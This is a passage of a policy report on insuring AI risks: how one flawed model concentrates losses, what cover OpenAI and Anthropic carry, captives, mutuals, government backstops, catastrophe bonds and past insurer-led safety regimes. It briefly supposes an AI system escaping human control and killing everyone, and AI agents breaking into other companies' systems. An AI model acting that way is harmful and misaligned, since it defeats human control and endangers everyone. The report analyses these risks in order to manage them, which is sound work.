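| 20 claims of $500,000 | $8 million | $2 million |
| 200 claims of $50,000 | Nothing | $2 million |

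The clause can therefore help either side. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Courts often look at whether losses happened close together in time and place, but that test helps little when a model gives the same false answer in different countries over several months. Trout and colleagues suggest naming the connecting cause in the policy, such as one bad dataset, though someone would still have to trace the false answer to that cause. An aggregation clause in one customer's policy also doesn't reduce the number of other policies affected.

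Sublimits are easier to apply. If 3,000 customers use the same model, a $250,000 sublimit on AI losses caps the insurer's total payments for damages at $750 million, compared with $15 billion if the limit were $5 million each. But customers then have to pay the part of any AI loss above $250,000 themselves.

Insurers could set higher limits if they knew which customers shared a model. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks this, or which agents rely on the same cloud companies, tools and data. Lopez and Nkameni propose balancing a portfolio across cloud providers, much as property insurers avoid covering too many houses in one flood zone. If 60 percent of an insurer's 10,000 customers depend on one provider, and a failure there leads 5 percent of them to claim $1 million each, the insurer pays $300 million. If its customers were spread equally across three providers, the same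 failure would cost it about $167 million. The insurer may have to turn away good customers to reach that balance, and the balance doesn't help if all the providers have the same fault.

Insurers also need catastrophe scenarios that estimate how large a shared failure could be. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have built such scenarios for cyber attacks, and Trout and colleagues want similar work for AI, with defined events and estimates of 1-in-100-year or 1-in-250-year losses. Without these scenarios, reinsurers have little basis for pricing this risk, and investors in catastrophe bonds lack an agreed measure of when a bond should pay.

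The most uncertain number in such a scenario is the share of users who would claim. If 32 percent of 10,000 customers depend on one developer and a flaw leads 1 percent of them to claim $1 million each, the insurer pays $32 million. If 20 percent claim, it pays $640 million. The CrowdStrike outage gives insurers some guidance on outages, but they have no comparable event for estimating how many users would claim if a model kept running and gave bad advice.

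## How frontier developers insure themselves: commercial limits, captives and mutuals

If a flaw in a foundation model harmed people in many countries, some would sue the developer as well as the businesses that used the model. The largest developers have some insurance against such claims, but far less than they could owe.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic carry

People familiar with OpenAI's policy told the Financial Times that the company had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged with help from the broker Aon (Criddle and Harris, 2025, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*). This is the best-known figure for a frontier developer's AI cover, and CSIS was still using it in September 2026. Another person said the amount was significantly lower, according to Insurance Journal (2025), but all the sources agreed that it fell far short of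 the possible claims.

That limit is six times the largest one the AI specialists sell. But it was only 0.5 percent of the $60 billion that OpenAI had raised by then, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). Anthropic's copyright settlement cost five times the limit.

Press coverage of Anthropic's October 2026 filing gives no limits for the company's insurance policies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, so this one is weak evidence of how much insurers could pay. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*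 (2026), Anthropic also warned that insurers may lack the necessary expertise, in which case more capital alone would not solve the problem.

Sellers reports that Anthropic also disclosed rising costs for directors and officers insurance. It mainly covers shareholders' lawsuits and would do little for people injured by an AI system. The indemnities in the same filing add to what Anthropic might owe, because they protect customers against some claims without limit, while Anthropic's own insurers cap what they pay.

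A $300 million limit like OpenAI's would equal about 0.2 percent of the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand when it filed, according to Mowshowitz.

In 2025 Trout counted Anthropic among the smaller developers, for which insurance should matter most. But Anthropic now has more than six times the $20 billion that Trout thought a company could insure, so a policy that size would give it little extra reason to take care, unless its spending commitments used up its own money first.

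### Why capacity stops where it does

An insurer risks only a small part of its capital on any one customer. Suppose an insurer with $5 billion of capital will commit no more than 0.3 percent of it, or $15 million, to an untested risk. A $300 million programme would then need 20 such insurers. A $3 billion programme would need 200, which is probably more than are willing to cover AI developers.

A higher price helps less than one might expect. If the 20 insurers charge 5 percent of the limit, they collect a total of $15 million a year, and one full loss costs them 20 years of premiums. They have no claims record from which to estimate whether such a loss happens once in 20 years or once in 200.

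Developers are also harder to insure than other large companies because of accumulation risk. An insurer that covers OpenAI and 2,000 businesses that use OpenAI's models could face claims from all of them after one bad update. It therefore has to add the developer's policy limit to its other losses from that event. In the Financial Times story, as quoted by Dawn, Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that the insurance sector broadly lacks enough capacity for model providers.

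Even where large policies are available, developers may not want them. At a premium of 5 percent of the limit, a $10 billion policy would cost $500 million a year. A developer that puts the chance of a $10 billion loss at 1 percent a year would get back only $100 million a year on average. If it has $131 billion in hand, it may prefer to cover such a loss itself.

### What a captive changes

OpenAI has considered setting aside some of its investors' money for claims, and has discussed creating a captive, an insurer that it would own. Criddle and Harris reported in October 2025 that OpenAI did not yet have one.

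A parent company creates a captive by putting in capital and getting a licence in a place such as Vermont or Bermuda. The captive then issues policies to the parent, collects premiums, invests them and pays claims. Vermont law requires at least $250,000 in capital for a captive that insures only its own group, and the regulator can demand more. Regulators are fairly relaxed about captives because the customer owns the insurer and can judge its finances. This reasoning is weaker for liability cover, because the people waiting for payment are outsiders.

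A captive can also buy reinsurance, which reinsurers seldom sell directly to non-insurers. For example, it could pay the first $100 million of a loss and reinsure the next $500 million. Where the law requires a policy from a licensed local insurer, such an insurer can issue the policy for a fee and pass the risk to the captive.

The tax advantage of a captive is mainly that the deduction comes earlier. An American company that sets money aside for future losses cannot deduct it until it owes or pays them, but it can usually deduct an insurance premium straight away. At the federal rate of 21 percent, a $100 million premium reduces this year's tax by $21 million. The tax authorities allow the deduction only if the captive spreads risk, for instance by insuring many subsidiaries or a good deal of outside business. A captive that insures only its parent generally does not qualify.

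None of this necessarily gives victims more money. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets causes $20 billion of harm. The table excludes reinsurance costs and assumes the developer has no other debts.

| Arrangement | Paid through the captive | Paid by the developer | Total for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No captive | – | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Captive with $1 billion of the developer's money | $1 billion | $9 billion | $10 billion |
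| The same captive with $2 billion of reinsurance | $3 billion | $9 billion | $12 billion |
| Captive with $1 billion of new money from investors | $1 billion | $10 billion | $11 billion |

A captive does help victims somewhat if the developer also owes money to others. Suppose it owes suppliers $30 billion, and everyone shares its assets in proportion to what they are owed. Without a captive, victims collect $4 billion. If $1 billion is in a captive that can pay only insurance claims, the suppliers cannot collect from it, and victims get about $4.5 billion. The extra money comes out of the suppliers' share. This could matter for a company like Anthropic, which has about $800 billion of computing commitments.

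A captive's effect on safety is weaker still. If it halves the developer's premium in return for better testing, the discount only moves money within the group, and the captive's managers ultimately work for the company they are supposed to judge. Some proposals for compulsory insurance would therefore bar developers from using captives. A reinsurer, however, would have its own money at stake and could insist on the testing. A large claim can also exhaust a captive's capital if it has too little, leaving the parent exposed.

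Captives are already spreading in the AI industry, but mostly for buildings and equipment. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) describes their use for physical risks at data centres, and *AI Data Centers Are Too Big to Insure* (International Business Times, 2026) suggests that the largest cloud companies may start to bypass ordinary insurers. Self-insurance suits these risks better than liability because the owner of a $20 billion data centre knows roughly the most it could lose if the building burned down.

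### How shipowners share large claims

Companies that cannot buy enough cover can also insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Shipowners have done this since 1855. A British law of 1854 had exposed them to new injury and damage claims that ordinary marine insurers did not want to cover (Afroze, 2026, *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*). Their mutuals, called protection and indemnity clubs, now insure more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

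Twelve clubs share their largest claims. The table shows how a $5 billion claim is divided among the layers Afroze describes for 2025–26. It adds the pool's usual upper limit of $100 million.

| Part of the claim | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club | $10 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | All twelve clubs | $90 million |
| $100 million to $3.1 billion | Mostly outside reinsurers | $3 billion |
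| Above $3.1 billion, up to about $9 billion | Shipowners in every club, through extra contributions | $1.9 billion |

The clubs also own a captive reinsurer, Hydra, which takes part of the risk. Unlike a single developer's captive, Hydra holds money from many companies. Outside reinsurers pay most of a very large claim, and their $3.1 billion layer is about ten times OpenAI's reported coverage limit.

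Sharing losses creates moral hazard, because each shipowner bears only a small part of the cost of its own carelessness. Afroze argues that sharing avoids moral hazard because everyone pays when one member has an accident, but this only gives the other owners a reason to watch each member. The clubs inspect ships, and they can charge a careless owner more or refuse to cover it. Refusal is a serious threat because many countries require ships to carry this insurance.

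The clubs are a less reliable model for compensating victims. Under their traditional rules, a club reimburses an owner only after the owner has paid the claim, so an injured person may get nothing if the owner goes bankrupt. Oil pollution treaties avoid this problem by letting victims claim directly from the insurer.

Afroze's own design for AI would let all victims claim directly, without proving fault. She proposes separate pools for finance, health care and human resources, with both AI vendors and deployers as members. Membership would be compulsory above a certain size, such as 10,000 AI employment decisions a year. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest. A pool could later recover its money from a member that had broken the rules.

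The many members of these pools could all depend on the same few foundation models. If one flaw cost each of the three pools $500 million, each would pay $50 million itself and pass $450 million to the shared layer. Split equally, the shared losses would still cost each pool $450 million, the same as without sharing. Afroze would also let a pool suspend cover for members with poor safety practices. The law would then need rules on whether a hospital without cover must switch off its AI, and on who would compensate a patient it injured in the meantime.

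### A mutual for frontier developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposes a mutual for frontier developers. Kvist and Dattani are co-founders of AIUC. The paper argues that courts are too slow and too poorly equipped to manage the risks of frontier AI, and that most lawsuits end in settlements that lawyers draft without experts investigating what went wrong. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. Members would have a reason to take this work seriously because they would pay for one another's failures.

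The same three proponents had earlier pointed to Benjamin Franklin's fire mutual of 1752 as a model, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. LawAI uses a similar example to explain the economics. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door. Its owner has little reason to pay for that protection, but an insurer that covers most of the neighbourhood benefits from it. Suppose a safety research programme costs $100 million a year and reduces the expected losses of each of five developers by $30 million. No developer would fund it alone, but a mutual that insured all five would reduce its expected losses by $150 million.

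Sharing large losses is harder among so few companies. Suppose each of the five puts $2 billion into the mutual. If one of them causes a $10 billion disaster, the mutual can pay for all of it, with $8 billion coming from rivals. Victims of a developer with few assets would be much better off than under a captive. But if a shared weakness leads to a $10 billion disaster at each of the five, the mutual can pay only $2 billion for each, which is what each put in. Shipping clubs rarely face this problem, because a collision in one ocean doesn't cause collisions elsewhere.

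A careful developer may also not want to share losses with a careless one. Suppose four members each have a 0.5 percent chance a year of a $10 billion disaster, and a fifth has a 2 percent chance. Expected losses total $400 million a year. If all five pay the same, each contributes $80 million, which is $30 million more than each careful member's own risk justifies. Charging by risk would fix this, but the mutual would need a reliable way to measure each member's risk, and ordinary insurers still lack one.

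The one good reason for careful developers to join anyway is that a mutual could make a disaster at a careless one less likely. Such a disaster could bring public anger and strict new rules for all of them. If it cost every other developer $5 billion in lost business, the careless company's risk would cost each careful one an expected $100 million a year. A mutual that made the careless company halve its risk would save each of them $50 million a year, more than they overpay. So the case for joining depends heavily on how much control the mutual would have over its worst member.

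Expulsion would be the mutual's strongest sanction, but with five members it could hardly use it. It would lose a fifth of its money and its influence over the company that most needed supervision. A shipowner without a mutual insurer may be unable to trade, but no comparable rule stops an uninsured developer from releasing a model. A developer with tens of billions of dollars could leave and pay its own claims.

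Peer review would be harder for AI developers than for nuclear operators, who review one another's plants but many of whom sell electricity in separate regions. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and a proper investigation of a failed model could reveal training methods or security weaknesses. The mutual could employ its own investigators and give members only their conclusions, which would better protect secrets but teach the other developers less from each incident.

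Competition law would limit what members could agree on. American federal law exempts the business of insurance from most antitrust rules where states regulate it, but the exemption doesn't cover boycotts. Setting premiums from shared loss data would probably qualify, but an agreement to delay new models looks much less like insurance. Standards that only the richest companies could meet might keep out new competitors. The European Commission investigated the shipping clubs' agreements in 2010 and closed the case two years later, so sharing claims among competitors is not necessarily unlawful. But Afroze thinks her AI pools would need a statute granting them some immunity, and a mutual with power over when its members release their models would need it more.

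## Catastrophic losses: government backstops, catastrophe bonds and what cannot be insured

Five developers that each put $2 billion into a mutual could pay for a $10 billion disaster, but not a $100 billion one. Covering losses above a certain size requires public money or capital from outside the insurance industry, and the worst losses would leave nobody to compensate.

### How large a loss private insurers can pay

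To an insurer, a catastrophe is a rare event that costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Trout and colleagues expect a loss in the low tens of billions to strain private insurers but not exceed what they can pay. They use $50 billion as a rough threshold for "societal-scale" losses, which private markets can hardly insure.

| Size of loss | Who could pay | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the low tens of billions of dollars | Private insurers and reinsurers | The attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion |
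| From about $50 billion into the trillions | Mainly governments, with some money from insurers and investors | The COVID-19 pandemic, with over $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States |
| Human extinction | Nobody | An AI system that escapes human control and kills everyone |

The first boundary depends on what insurers are willing to cover as well as on their capital. They paid the September 11 claims, but many then excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. Trout reports that the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Because lenders require insurance, the loss of cover also halted large construction projects. For AI, insurers have committed only a small part of what they could pay, since the largest reported coverage limit for a frontier developer is about $300 million.

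### Why nobody can insure an existential loss

Insurance moves money from people who have not suffered a loss to people who have, so it cannot cover human extinction, which would leave no claimants and no insurer. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments could not pay either.

An insurer has less reason to prevent a disaster long before that point. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $10 billion, and the developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A precaution costing $50 million a year would halve that chance. It would save society an expected $500 million a year but save the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer could not offer a discount large enough to pay for it.

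Removing the policy limit would not help much, because the insurer's capital would then act as the limit. An insurer with $10 billion in capital would go bankrupt whether the disaster cost $20 billion or $1 trillion, so it gains nothing from working out which is more likely.

Insurance could still reduce extreme risks indirectly if the weaknesses behind them also cause smaller losses. An insurer that pays when AI agents break into other companies' systems has a reason to demand better containment, which might also make a complete loss of control less likely. Trout and colleagues think covering such related risks may help. This approach would not help with a danger that causes no smaller accidents first.

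The alternative is to make developers pay before a disaster. Gabriel Weil would do this through punitive damages after smaller accidents. Trout objects that courts would have to guess how closely each accident was related to a catastrophe, and that developers might find spending on good lawyers more reliable than spending on good engineering. Trout would have the government charge developers a fee instead.

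### Three public schemes

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear plants to carry insurance and caps what they owe the public after an accident. The plant's insurer pays first, up to $500 million for each reactor site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The owners of all large reactors then pay up to about $158 million per reactor, whichever plant has the accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95 reactors, so this second layer comes to about $15 billion. Owners pay only after an accident, in yearly instalments of about $25 million per reactor, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years.

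Above the cap, the Act commits Congress to consider what further compensation victims need, without guaranteeing any amount. This is a weaker commitment than CSIS and Trout and colleagues suggest when they describe the federal government as standing behind both layers.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and repays part of their losses from large attacks. The Treasury secretary must first certify the attack, which must have caused more than $5 million in losses. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* explains that payments start once the year's losses pass $200 million. Each insurer's deductible is 20 percent of its premiums in the eligible types of insurance, and the Treasury pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above that. An insurer with $1 billion of eligible premiums and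 $700 million of claims would pay the first $200 million and $100 million of the remaining $500 million, and the Treasury would pay the other $400 million.

Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, although the Treasury must recover some of its spending through surcharges on later commercial premiums. Congress has gradually moved more of the cost to insurers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a 2015 law doubled the yearly threshold and cut the federal share from 85 to 80 percent. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

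Britain created Pool Re in 1993, after a bombing campaign by the Provisional IRA drove commercial reinsurers out of the market. Pool Re is a mutual that reinsures its members' terrorism cover. Members pay the first part of each loss, and a fund built from their premiums pays the next part. If the fund runs out, the British Treasury lends Pool Re the money, and Pool Re repays the loan from later premiums. In 2018 Pool Re began to cover physical damage from cyber terrorism.

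| | Price-Anderson Act | US terrorism programme | Pool Re |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A nuclear accident that harms the public | Attacks the Treasury secretary certifies, with losses above $200 million in a year | An attack on property that the British government certifies as terrorism |
| Who pays first | The plant's insurer | Each insurer, up to its deductible | Each insurer, up to its retention |
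| Who pays next | Owners of all large reactors | The Treasury (80%) and insurers (20%) | Pool Re's fund and its reinsurers |
| What happens at the top | Congress decides | Payments stop at $100 billion | The Treasury lends money |

### Designs for an AI backstop

CSIS would base an AI backstop on the Price-Anderson Act, so that the industry's money is at risk before the public's. It credits AIUC's July 2026 report with a sketch in which private insurance pays about the first $500 million and an industry pool pays the next layer, in the low tens of billions. But the $500 million in the report's text is the private layer for nuclear plants, and the proportions in its diagram of an AI version are labelled illustrative, so the figures are not an estimate of what AI requires.

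Suppose five developers promise $4 billion each to such a pool, and one of them causes a $60 billion loss.

| Part of the loss | Who pays | With a federal guarantee | With a liability cap and no guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $0.5 billion | The developer's insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Next $20 billion | The five developers | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Last $39.5 billion | The federal government | $39.5 billion | Nothing |
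| Total for victims | | $60 billion | $20.5 billion |

If Congress copied the nuclear liability cap without adding a guarantee, victims would collect about 34 cents on the dollar unless Congress later voted for more.

The developers' layer is also less secure than the nuclear one. Each developer would owe about 25 times what an owner owes for one reactor, and would have to pay just after a disaster had scared away customers and investors. If two of the five could not pay, the pool would collect only $12 billion.

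*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also proposes three tiers: compulsory private insurance, an industry-run pool, and federal reinsurance for extreme events. But this pool would cover recurring, non-catastrophic losses. It would need regular contributions, and most of a $60 billion loss could fall directly on the government.

Under Trout's 2024 proposal, developers would pay a fee directly to the government, with no insurer involved, for each training run above a certain size. The government would cover losses that no private insurer could pay. If experts put the chance that a training run leads to a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $100 million. Developers would pay whether or not a disaster happened, so the fee could also reflect the risk of extinction, which a payment made after a disaster could not.

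The fee depends on a survey of experts, including the developers' own. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. In simplified form:

Score = ln(actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share)

If 30 percent of respondents say the risk is above 1 in 10,000, but respondents had predicted that 15 percent would say so, each person who gave that answer scores ln(30 ÷ 15), or 0.69. Those who gave the opposite answer score ln(70 ÷ 85), or −0.19. Respondents score highest by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same, but an honest group can still be wrong about a disaster nobody has seen.

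Developers would want to understate the risk to keep their fees low. Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answers when calculating its own fee. This removes the incentive to understate the risk, but a developer could then exaggerate it to raise its rivals' fees.

Some of the revenue would go to safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with many supporters. A project's total funding would be the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $25 million, of which the government would pay $20 million. If a single developer gave the whole $5 million, the project would get no public money.

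CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop now but set its size only once loss data are available from an incident database. It argues that if private insurance is sufficient, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. But a guarantee is worth money even in years when nobody uses it. If the government had a 0.2 percent chance each year of paying the full $39.5 billion in the example, private cover for that layer would cost at least $79 million a year, so providing it free would subsidize developers.

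### Moral hazard and the problem of defining the event

Trout and colleagues call the American terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. By contrast, the Price-Anderson system for nuclear plants has earned the government a modest net revenue. However, the government originally set each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power by a fixed rate, which, as Trout notes, gave owners no reason to run their plants more safely.

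The usual defence of a backstop is that governments already bear the risk of catastrophic losses. They cannot credibly promise to let a major industry collapse or leave disaster victims without help, so developers may expect a rescue even if no law provides one. A formal scheme could reduce moral hazard by charging developers for this protection and setting safety conditions. That works only if the fees reflect risk, which insurers cannot reliably measure for frontier AI.

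Someone also has to decide whether an event qualifies. CSIS recommends that the law specify the type of model failure, the minimum loss and the official who certifies the event. It cites the drug company Merck's $1.4 billion claim for the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which its insurers disputed under an exclusion for acts of war. The case was settled more than six years after the attack. An official would decide faster but might hesitate to blame an important domestic company.

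The terrorism programme would not cover an AI accident, because terrorism requires intent. It leaves the same gap for cyber losses. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, told the Treasury that terrorism is probably only a fraction of the risk that companies buy cyber insurance to cover, and recommended a separate federal reinsurance programme.

A reactor accident has a known location, a start date and one licensed operator, whereas a faulty model might give harmful medical advice in many countries for six months, through software from hundreds of companies. If it injured 200,000 people, with average damages of $300,000, the loss would also be $60 billion. But the private layers in the example would pay about 68,000 claims before anyone needed the public money. Officials would have to decide which injuries the model caused, whether foreign victims could claim, and how much of the fault lay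 with deployers.

Congress could simplify claims by making the AI developer solely responsible to victims, much as nuclear law directs claims to the plant operator. But unlike a plant operator, a developer often does not control how its model is used or changed, for example by a hospital.

Leung and colleagues think a federal AI backstop has poor political prospects because no disaster has forced governments and insurers to act. Pool Re and the terrorism programme both followed attacks. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act before any major accident, but electric companies were then refusing to build nuclear plants without it. AI developers are building models without such a law, so Congress is under less pressure to pass one.

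### Catastrophe bonds and parametric contracts

Investors can also take on some of this risk through catastrophe bonds. They put money into a special company that keeps it in safe assets, and the sponsor, usually an insurer, pays them a yearly return called a coupon. If a defined disaster happens, the sponsor receives some or all of the money; otherwise the investors get it back. The sponsor knows the money is there, but pays more than it would for ordinary reinsurance, because a reinsurer can use the same capital to back many policies.

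Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose such bonds for frontier developers. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk. They assume that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would demand an extra return of four to six times that amount. If five developers paid $10 million each a year, they could buy the following cover:

| | At the lower price | At the higher price |
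|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 2% | 2% |
| Extra return for investors | 4 × 2% = 8% | 6 × 2% = 12% |
| Coupon | 10% | 14% |
| Cover for $50 million a year | $500 million | About $357 million |
| Expected payout a year | $10 million | About $7 million |

The developers would pay five to seven times the expected payout for cover that would meet less than 1 percent of a $60 billion loss. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

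They would also make each developer pay a surcharge based on outside safety assessments. Trout and colleagues doubt that investors could price the bonds well, because developers know far more about their systems than investors do. If a bond did not sell, Reti and Weil would take that as a sign of higher risk than developers or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that investors did not trust the assessments or understand when the bond would pay.

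Catastrophe bonds normally appeal to investors because the disasters they cover, such as hurricanes, have little to do with share prices. A serious AI disaster would probably make technology shares fall just as the bondholders lost their money. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could hedge by betting against those shares, but this would add to the cost of holding the bond.

A catastrophe bond needs a trigger, the condition under which it pays the sponsor. A trigger based on court-awarded damages would closely match the sponsor's actual liability, but the damages could take years to establish. A trigger based on total losses across the industry would avoid arguments over which developer was at fault, but would weaken each developer's incentive to take care.

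A contract with a parametric trigger pays faster because payment depends on a measurement, such as wind speed, instead of an assessment of the loss. Insurers can sell parametric contracts directly or use the trigger in a bond. For example, a contract could pay an insurer $300 million if a particular AI service is down for more than 24 hours.

| What happens | The insurer's loss | Payment |
|---|---|---|
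| A 30-hour outage over a holiday, when most customers are closed | $20 million | $300 million |
| A 20-hour outage on a busy working day | $400 million | Nothing |
| The service stays up but gives wrong tax advice for three months | $2 billion | Nothing |

This mismatch between payment and loss is called basis risk. It is especially serious for AI, because a faulty model can keep running. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside when a measurable failure occurs and paying it out only after a court confirms liability. That would prevent some unjustified payments but not help in the second and third cases, where the measurement misses the loss.

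Trout and colleagues estimate that cyber catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5 percent of the cyber market. The insurer Beazley sponsored the first, for $45 million, in January 2023. About a year later, the reinsurer Hannover Re announced a $13.75 million bond that pays after a long cloud outage, a design that could also work for AI outages. No AI catastrophe bond is publicly known, and investors have not yet agreed on what should trigger a payout.

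### How insurers have priced earlier catastrophes

Insurers must price any private layer of cover below a government backstop. In the appendix to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout reviews how insurers handled four kinds of catastrophe. Trout concludes that they cope fairly well with dangers they have recognised, even if they cannot measure them exactly, but fail badly with dangers they have not considered.

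Terrorism is the clearest example of insurers failing to price a catastrophic risk. Before September 2001, American insurers typically included it in standard commercial policies at no extra charge, even after attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Silent AI cover, where a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI risks, is similar today.

Life insurers had planned for a surge in deaths and came through the COVID-19 pandemic fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses' lost income had not expected long lockdowns, and courts ruled against some that thought their policies excluded pandemics. Cyber insurers also paid more claims than expected, which Trout attributes to criminals exploiting the sudden move to remote work.

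Nuclear insurers did better. They estimated one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years, which was a good estimate for its time but would be too high now. Since about 1980, American plants have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, which suggests a rate below about one in 1,300.

American cyber insurers' low claims in 2017 are weaker evidence of sound pricing than Trout takes them to be. Claims came to only 32.4 percent of premiums, although the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $60 million and $3 billion respectively. That figure excludes the largest known claim, Merck's $1.4 billion for NotPetya, because Merck claimed under property policies. As with silent AI cover, much of the loss fell on insurers that had not charged for the risk.

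Policy limits also protected the insurers that did well. The most that American nuclear insurers will pay for an accident, adjusted for inflation, has barely risen since 1957. Their record is evidence only that they can price the first few hundred million dollars of losses from a nuclear disaster.

### A yearly disaster exercise for AI

Governments could also require insurers to estimate the losses from an AI disaster before one happens. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying an exercise from the American terrorism insurance programme. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers estimate what they and the government would have to pay. Participation has been compulsory since 2017, except for insurers with less than $10 million in relevant premiums. At least 90 percent of relevant insurers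 respond, and an outside organisation combines their answers so that no single company's figures are visible.

In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury supplies the coordinates of the crash and the types of building affected. Insurers then estimate costs such as property damage and disability claims, and work out how much falls within their deductibles. In an earlier scenario involving nuclear plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion.

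An AI scenario might describe a cyberattack, a financial crash or the release of a biological weapon. Insurers already model much of the damage from such events, whether or not AI causes them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) makes a theoretical case for combining scenarios with underwriting, because analysts who rely on past experience do not list the worst events and so cannot assign probabilities to them. Writing the scenarios could also reveal precautions that governments and companies can take immediately.

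The proposal would be cheap, since the whole terrorism programme costs $4–7 million a year to run. It would also reach many more insurers than voluntary exercises do. An estimated 700 or more insurers took part in the Treasury's exercise in 2017, while 57 underwriting firms took part in a Lloyd's exercise in 2023.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI disaster might be global and set off other disasters, which would make it much harder to model than a bomb in one city. They expect underwriting to keep the exercise realistic by giving less weight to implausible events. But in its exercise, the Treasury asks insurers what an event would cost, not how likely it is. A $240 billion disaster has an expected cost of $240 million a year if its annual chance is 1 in 1,000, and $2.4 million if it is 1 in 100,000. An AI version would also have to include estimates of probability before anyone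 could use it to set a premium or a backstop fee.

It would also have to count uninsured losses. If insurers reported only what their policies would pay, each new AI exclusion would reduce the reported loss from the imagined disaster, even though the disaster would do just as much harm.

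## What insurers did for safety in fire, boilers, cars, nuclear power and cyber security

Insurers can use an exercise like the Treasury's to estimate what a disaster would cost them, but not to prevent one. Supporters of regulation by insurance go further, claiming that insurers reduce harm by setting, pricing and checking safety practices. Insurers have tried to do this in several industries since the eighteenth century, and the evidence that they succeeded is much stronger in some industries than in others.

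### The tools and the argument about them

An insurer has eight main ways to reduce losses.

| Tool | How it can reduce losses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | The customer pays the first part of each loss | A driver pays the first $500 of a repair |
| Risk-based price | Safer customers pay less | Motor insurers often gave 20 percent off for Lojack, a device that helps police find stolen cars |
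| Condition of cover | The customer must take a precaution to get a policy | Cyber insurers require a second login step |
| Inspection | The insurer's engineers look for faults | Nuclear insurers inspect power plants |
| Refusal | The riskiest customers go uninsured, which may stop them from operating | Early fire insurers turned away wooden houses |
| Claims investigation | The insurer can refuse to pay a customer who lied or broke the policy's terms | A company falsely states that it has a security control |
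| Safety research | Insurers jointly fund tests that no single customer would pay for | Car crash tests |
| Lobbying | Insurers press governments for stricter rules | The campaign for compulsory airbags |

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can often regulate safety better than governments, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps whatever it saves by preventing a loss. Competition helps too, since an insurer that knows of a cheap precaution can require it and undercut its rivals.

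Suppose a warehouse has expected fire losses of $10,000 a year, and sprinklers would cut them by 60 percent. The insurer can offer a discount of up to $6,000, and the owner will install sprinklers if they cost less than the discount. Ben-Shahar and Logue call this a menu in a condensed version of their paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A law requiring sprinklers everywhere would also bind owners whose sprinklers would cost more than they save.

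Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that most of these tools only limit the harm that insurance itself causes. Suppose 1,000 uninsured factories have ten fires a year. Once insured, their owners become less careful and the number rises to 13, then the insurer's inspections bring it down to 11. The inspections prevented two fires, but there is still one more than without insurance. To show that insurance reduces harm overall, a study needs a figure for the harm that would occur without insurance, and few studies have one.

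Insurers may also have little reason to invest in a customer's safety when the customer can switch to a rival. A safety visit that costs $20,000 and prevents $8,000 of claims a year for five years is worth making, but the insurer loses $12,000 on it if the customer leaves after one year.

A liability insurer can also save money without preventing any harm, for instance by helping a customer hide evidence of carelessness. Trout, who favours regulation by insurance, lists several such failures. Studies found that insurers of company directors often do little to prevent misconduct, and that employment practices insurers mainly coach employers on avoiding lawsuits.

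### Fire and electricity

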